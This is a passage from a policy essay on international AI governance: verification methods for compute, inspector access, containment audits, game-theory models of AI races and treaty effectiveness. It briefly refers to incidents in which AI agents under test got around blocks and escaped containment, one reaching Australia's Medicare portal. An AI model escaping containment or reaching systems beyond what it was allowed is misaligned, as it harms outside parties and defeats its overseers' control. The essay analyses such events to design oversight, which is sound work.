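Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. In principle, any one layer would be enough to answer all four questions, so if one failed, the others would still work.

| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Attackers often break such features |
| Network taps | Devices copy samples of the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
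| Sensors | Devices measure power use and compare it with the declared work | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors in confidence | A small, loyal group may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Other states cannot easily check their claims |

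The last three layers need little new technology, and governments could start using them soon. A whistleblower programme could offer anonymity and financial rewards, and inspectors could regularly meet employees in person so that an employer could not easily cut off contact. It is unclear how well this would work, particularly in a country where reporting a violation to foreigners could lead to prison.

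The first three layers need much more work. Intel reported 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the security features that such checks would rely on. Engineers often cannot repair a fault in a chip after manufacture. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors would avoid this expense because technicians could attach some of them to existing chips, though they might have to install millions.

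*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that the first layer, the mechanisms for chips, would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A serious programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The estimate is rough, and a crisis could speed up the work, but even mid-2032 is a long way off at the present pace of AI progress.

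Funders do not seem to treat monitoring hardware as urgent. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants from 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and between $2 million and $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware. They want governments to pay for pilot projects and then invite skilled attackers to try to break the results.

The prospects are better for domestic regulation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, governments can already use cloud companies' records, customer identity checks, and methods for telling from outside whether a data centre is training a model or running one. These are enough for licensing and reporting when the cloud company is honest, but not for checks between rival countries, where a government might help its companies cheat.

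In a standing forum, Britain and Canada could check each other's regulators with today's methods, because neither expects the other to hide a data centre. But the United States and China would want much stronger proof before either gave up an advantage in AI.

### Access and secrets

Giving inspectors more access to a model helps them test it but also gives them more to steal. The clearest risk is to the model's weights, since anyone who copies them has the finished model, but training methods are valuable too. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues expect states with weaker AI industries to be tempted to use AI inspections the same way.

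Secrecy can also make it hard to set a standard. Suppose a body requires tests for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer finds a way to get the same abilities with a tenth of the computing power. The body should lower its threshold to 10^25, but the developer has a strong incentive to keep the method secret. The body might still detect the improvement, without learning how the method works, if it knows how much computing power each model used and how well it performs.

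The certification plan protects secrets by leaving inspections to the developer's home regulator. Foreign governments then have to trust that regulator, which may want the developer to beat its foreign rivals. The IAEA's handling of intelligence offers a compromise for sensitive cases. Governments can brief the agency's head and a few staff in private, and the agency limits who sees the material and punishes leaks.

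Technology could reduce the trust needed. With confidential computing, a developer and an inspector agree on a test program whose code both have read. The developer supplies the model and the inspector supplies the questions, both encrypted. A chip runs the program without showing either side the other's material, and releases only a signed result. The British institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. The pilot is encouraging, but it involved willing partners and does not show that the method would stop a hostile intelligence service.

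Another option is a small computer centre that the inspector and the developer guard together. The inspector supplies and runs the machines, while the developer controls the room and limits what leaves it. The inspector can test a whole model there, but the developer might let out only a "pass" or "fail" result.

Such a short answer protects secrets but is a poor basis for an investigation. An inspector who sees a strange result will want to ask new questions, and each answer reveals a little more about the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day do this work, since an operator could erase their memory afterwards. For now, the two sides would have to agree in advance on how much an inspector may learn and what happens when a result is unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving on to a closer investigation, a temporary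 halt at the data centre and partial penalties.

### Checks for smaller tests

Much of this research focuses on large training runs. A system that monitors only for months of work on thousands of chips could miss a test like those behind the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, which can use far less computing power. Baker and colleagues also do not promise to verify rules on a company's general cybersecurity, which would include many containment rules.

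The checks for containment are more ordinary. An auditor could look at network settings, read logs from a random sample of tests, and ask engineers whether they stop an agent when it tries to get around a block. To check a 72-hour reporting rule, the auditor could compare the date the security team recorded an incident with the date the affected government received a warning. In the Medicare case, the two dates were at least 29 days apart.

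An honest company could pass such an audit without revealing any model weights. But auditors would need a second source, such as the cloud provider's records or a protected report from an employee, because a company could delete its logs. In a country where the government controlled both the provider and the employees, outsiders might not learn of a failed containment test until the agent reached their own networks.

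## Would a standing forum do more good than harm?

The main argument for a standing forum is that unsafe AI in one country can harm people in another. Australians had no part in OpenAI's decision about how to contain the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. A company that bears only part of the losses from an accident tends to spend too little on preventing one, and so does a government whose voters would not be the victims.

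A forum could also save work. Chatham House points out that common evaluation methods would let developers, particularly in poorer countries, show that they comply with several countries' rules without paying for a new certificate for each one. A forum would also give more governments a say, since 118 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN.

Another reason is that a state may want strict safeguards but fear that a rival will overtake it by cutting corners. Natorski quotes Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, who expected in 2019 that multilateral organisations could give states a joint forum to signal "sincere commitment". Whether even a sincere commitment would hold depends on what a state would gain by breaking it.

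### A game with two states

In a simple model, two states each choose strict or lax safeguards for frontier AI without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one state's payoffs, where a higher number is better. The other state's payoffs are the same.

| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Own safeguards are strict | 4 | 1 |
| Own safeguards are lax | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both are strict. But if only one is strict, it gets a payoff of just 1, because it bears the burden of its safeguards and still faces the danger from its rival.

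Let p be the probability one state assigns to the other being strict. Strict safeguards are then worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, on average, and lax safeguards are worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Strict is the better choice when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is above one half. A state that puts the probability at 40% expects 2.2 from being strict and 2.4 from being lax, so it will be lax. At 60% it expects 2.8 from being strict and 2.6 from being lax, so it will be strict.

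In this game, a forum can help without any power to punish. Suppose each state thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will choose strict safeguards. If regular meetings, shared test results and visits to each other's institutes raise that estimate to 60%, both will choose strict safeguards out of self-interest. With even a weak penalty of half a point for being lax, a state would need to be only 25% sure of its rival's strictness to choose strict safeguards itself.

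Now suppose that a lax state gets 5 instead of 3 when its rival is strict, perhaps because it wins a decisive lead. If p is the probability that the rival is strict, lax safeguards are worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always 1 more than strict safeguards are worth. A state should now be lax even if it is certain that its rival will be strict, so talk fails unless being lax carries a penalty of more than 1.

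That penalty has to be larger if a state might not be caught. If inspectors caught only one lax state in five, the penalty would have to be greater than 5, which is more than a state can gain in any square of the table. But the penalty doesn't have to come from an international body. If the states play the game every year, a state that cheats gains 1 this year but could lose 2 in every later year, because its rival will stop being strict. That deters any state that cares enough about the future, but only if its rival finds out about the cheating.

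The two states may also have different payoffs. If only one of them would get 5 by being lax alone, it will be lax whatever the other does. The other will expect this and be lax too, so one state's strong temptation to be lax can prevent cooperation.

### Which version resembles AI?

Game theorists call the first version a trust dilemma or stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. They call the second a prisoner's dilemma.

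*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by the intensity of the rivalry. Safety work slows capability growth, so both states cut it to the minimum. This result follows almost automatically from the formula, which has no term for an accident that hurts both. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, also describes a prisoner's dilemma, because no third party can enforce cooperation. It nevertheless concludes that states have an international obligation to address the threat.

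On the other side, Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In its example, a state's payoff is 5 if nobody races, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), apply the stag hunt to more ordinary risks. They argue that the United States and China could both gain in part by preventing mistakes, such as escalation after one side overestimates the threat from the other.

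These writers all chose payoffs that match their view of the danger, so their examples cannot settle the dispute. Two newer models are more useful because they show what would change the answer.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. Both race if they consider a catastrophe minor compared with losing the race, and both pause if they consider it ruinous. Between these extremes, under some conditions each state will pause only if it trusts the other, and under others the leader pauses while the state behind it tries to catch up. A smaller prize for the winner and more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence each make a pause easier to sustain.

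The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The authors concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they think it is growing because fear of AI is rising. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. A government's choice, however, depends on its own estimate of the danger, which may be quite different from the public's.

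In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies instead of two states, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change its speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study is for both to race. At high risk, racing is no longer stable but pacing is, where the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits. At medium risk, both outcomes are possible.

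If this is roughly right, a forum would matter most when risk is moderate. At low risk nobody would listen to it, and at high risk companies would have reason to slow down without it. Faster safety research would also make pacing easier, though in the model even very fast research does not rule out a race. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company can build a large lead before its rival notices. This is a reason for companies to tell outsiders about unreleased AI models, which hardly any current rule requires.

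*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which players chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. The unsafe choice always earned more points in a single round. Over the whole race, however, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Safety was better for both once the risk of disaster exceeded about 13%. A disaster in the experiment hurt only the player who caused it, whereas a serious AI accident could also hurt a careful rival, so states have more reason to cooperate than the players did.

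AI probably involves both versions of the game, depending on the rule. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-based tests for AI systems, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. It treats standard-setting as a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from sharing a standard but may disagree about which one. An incident rule looks like a stag hunt, because warning Australia in August instead of September would have caused OpenAI some embarrassment but not reduced any lead over its competitors. A rule that kept a much better model off the market for a year would look more like a prisoner's dilemma.

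### One forum or many?

Even governments that want to cooperate may not want a new body for it. The United States has asked the G20 not to create one. The UN, the OECD and the technical committees already work on AI, and a new organisation would compete with them for money and for the few experts who understand frontier models.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to compare a single umbrella body with a patchwork of institutions. A central body can be cheaper for its members, because they send delegates to one place and pay one secretariat. It can also be more powerful. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

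A patchwork of separate bodies can produce contradictions that nobody has the authority to fix. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly thirty years to agree on reducing them. Powerful states can also move negotiations on a subject to whichever body suits them. Developed countries resisted discussing intellectual property in the UN's trade and development body, pushed it to a specialised agency and then took it to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries.

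But several venues can also rescue a stalled negotiation. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN process and obtained a ban through a separate treaty. Institutions can also coordinate without a central authority, and sometimes they become more integrated. A web of trade agreements did so before the WTO replaced it, though that took decades.

Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body with a manageable set of issues could be better than the patchwork of existing bodies, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For the time being, they recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict each other, take steps to work together, and fill gaps on their own.

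Six years later, the third point is the weakest. The bodies do cooperate to some extent, and Singapore's proposal to ISO, for example, built on the safety institutes' joint tests. But they have not filled the gaps on capability thresholds, containment during tests or systems that companies keep internal, even after the incidents of summer 2026. This supports giving those tasks to an institution, though not necessarily a new one. If the network of safety institutes or the OECD took them on, with a wider membership, there would be less duplication.

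### Slow talks and weak rules

A worldwide agreement could take years. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues also compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI to be especially difficult because a few states have far more at stake than the rest, and companies know more about it than governments do.

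The former OECD official writing in IPS Journal replies that governments move quickly when they start with a task instead of a perfect institution. One example is the OECD framework against corporate tax avoidance, which produced a 15% minimum tax in 2021. But by the official's own account, that effort unravelled when Donald Trump withdrew the United States. An AI agreement without American support could fail in the same way. Smaller steps are less vulnerable to a withdrawal. A handful of countries could agree on a form for incident reports in months, and the form would still be useful if one of them left.

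A related worry is that a forum that needs everyone's consent may adopt only rules weak enough for its most reluctant member to accept. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that the American president could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway.

A body can avoid this by starting with a few committed members and strict rules, then admitting others. It can also start with modest rules and tighten them. The Montreal Protocol did so, with targets and timetables that varied by country, and phased out most ozone-depleting substances. However, Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) notes that the protocol was also a model for Kyoto, which most observers consider a disappointment.

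Ozone was an easier problem than AI safety in at least two ways. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Like those chemicals, AI has few leading producers, but a company can't replace a model's dangerous skill in cyberattack with a harmless version that customers value just as much. Rules on containment and reporting are closer to the ozone case, since a company can follow them and still sell its product.

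### Standards that age badly

A forum could also do harm by entrenching the wrong standard. Members might agree on a test that later models pass easily, but have no majority for revising it. International organisations often have trouble changing course, as the International Labour Organization did when it tried to reform its procedures in the 1990s. Cihon and colleagues warn that the public failure of a leading AI body could discredit better proposals, and that an ineffective body might survive and block them.

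Safety work might even make companies less careful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model of technology races in which investment in safety can raise overall risk, because developers feel able to deploy immature systems sooner. An international certificate could have this effect if buyers and regulators relied on it too much.

Expiry dates are the usual remedy for outdated rules. A threshold might lapse after a year unless members renewed it. But if renewal required consensus, a single state could end the rule by refusing to agree. It would be safer to keep the old threshold until a majority replaced it. Someone must also notice when a test no longer works. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of international security agreements, recommends a strong technical staff that can interpret model evaluations, interview experts and find new ways to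 detect violations. Such staff would be expensive and hard to recruit from companies that pay far more.

### Capture and leaks

Companies could influence a single forum more easily than twenty separate bodies, because they would need to lobby in only one place. The World Health Organization faced criticism over corporate influence during the 2009 influenza pandemic. A bloc of states could also take control of the forum, especially if one country paid most of the budget.

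The present arrangement does little to prevent this. A company with hundreds of policy staff can attend every meeting in Geneva, Paris and New York, but a small government or charity has to choose among them. Cihon and colleagues noticed that leading AI companies sent representatives to an OECD expert group but did not appear to give similar priority to UN meetings. A single forum would at least make such influence easier to see if it published who had commented on a draft and what changed afterwards. Mengesha suggests rotating the members of the technical panel in the proposed crisis registry, which would make it harder for a company to build a lasting relationship with the people who judge its plans.

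The risk of leaks depends on what the forum does. Writing a standard or receiving a short incident warning would require little information that a spy would want. Testing unreleased models would be much riskier. For crisis plans, Mengesha proposes open access to the scenarios but restricted access to the answers. A forum could likewise publish its testing method but keep the most dangerous questions secret. If governments accepted one institute's result instead of each asking for the model, the forum might even reduce the number of places that hold sensitive material.

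### Losing a lead

American opponents of restrictions most often object that China would benefit. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence that China would not stop, the institute cited the announcement by Alibaba's chief executive of a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

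This is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but it is weaker against a rule that takes effect only when both countries have adopted it, and against rules that cause little delay. If developers in both countries had to wait 30 days for an agreed test, which is no longer than the American previews can already last, the rule would not put the United States at a disadvantage to its rival.

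A stronger claim, published in Lawfare, is that a close race is itself a reason for a truce, because if both powers get transformative AI at about the same time, neither can dominate the other. However, in the model of Roussel and colleagues, nearly level states are the most tempted to race, because a small shortcut could decide who wins. The two points are compatible, since a close race increases both what the two sides would gain from an agreement and what each could gain by cheating.

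The Lowy Institute concludes pessimistically that in a winner-takes-all contest states cannot rely on trust and have to change the structure of the game. In the earlier example, that would mean lowering the 5 or adding a penalty. Governments could lower the 5 by promising to share the benefits of advanced AI, so that coming second was less frightening, or by watching each other closely enough that nobody could get far ahead in secret. No proposed forum could do this for the United States and China without the active help of both.

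Talk of a race can also make one more likely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments profess support for responsible AI, but arms-race language leads them to postpone or weaken actual limits. If each government tells its public that the other will never hold back, everyone comes to see restraint as less likely. A forum that published reliable information about safeguards in both countries might correct some of this, though the information might also confirm the fear that the other side won't hold back.

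### Could national law do the job?

Yann LeCun sees the recent incidents as mainly engineering failures, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act sufficient. If both are right, countries should enforce good engineering at home and don't need another international body.

The case for relying on national regulation is stronger than supporters of a forum usually admit. American companies ran the tests behind the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, so one American law on containment might have prevented both. Congress could in principle pass such a law without negotiating with other countries. National regulators can also fine companies, which an international forum probably could not do.

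But Australia cannot pass American law, and the US federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Even if Congress acted, the law would not cover a Chinese or French developer whose agent escaped next. Other industries also have international rules for engineering failures. Aircraft crash because of faulty parts and poor maintenance, and governments agree on common safety standards because aircraft fly over other countries.

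LeCun's objection limits what a forum should do. Careless testing justifies a containment rule but not an agency that can stop AI development. Justifying such an agency would require separate evidence that the models themselves could become uncontrollable.

### Do treaties change what states do?

A forum created by treaty might have no effect. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic review of treaties' effects across different fields. Over ten years, the researchers searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. Mathieu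 Poirier, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

The researchers found that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but they found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was not about children, was associated with less. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, since they face few consequences for ignoring them.

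Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties did better when fewer countries negotiated them, and when they came from economic organisations such as the OECD or the WTO rather than from UN agencies.

These findings deserve weight, partly because the researchers published their plan beforehand. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists comparisons by subject, enforcement and number of countries, so the team did not choose them after seeing the results.

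The study has limits too. It covers only 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers tend to study famous ones with good data. The team converted the results into z-statistics, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from chance, so even a modest effect can score highly in trade research, where datasets are often very large. States also choose which treaties to join, so it is hard to separate what a treaty did from what its members would have done anyway. Averages can also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty that few people would call a failure.

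The closest comparison for AI is probably with security and environmental treaties, which have a discouraging record. Under a frontier AI agreement, states would have to give something up now to avoid a shared danger later. Trade agreements reward members quickly, and a country that breaks the rules can expect its partners to retaliate, so they are closer to the first version of the game. An AI body that only collected declarations would lack these features, but one whose members refused to buy models that had failed an agreed test would have some of them, because a careless developer would lose sales.

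The result on transparency counts against many of the 2026 proposals, which depend on registries and published reports, but it applies less to incident warnings. A human rights report works, if at all, by embarrassing a government into changing its behaviour, whereas a warning is useful because the owner of a server can learn from it which security hole to close.

Economic organisations may have a better record because they mostly negotiate economic treaties, so that record does not show that the OECD would be a better home for AI than the UN. The finding on size is also hard to apply. Poirier mentioned groups of fewer than five countries, which could include the United States and China but would leave out nearly everyone else who might be harmed.

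The researchers also found larger effects in studies that measured from a treaty's signing than in those that measured from its ratification or entry into force. They think the negotiations themselves, with their meetings and press coverage, may change behaviour more than the law does later. Another explanation is that governments sign when they have already begun to change. If negotiations do affect behaviour on their own, AI talks could be worth holding even if they never produced a treaty. In that case, governments should try to agree on practical steps, such as naming an office to receive incident warnings, while ministers are still paying attention.
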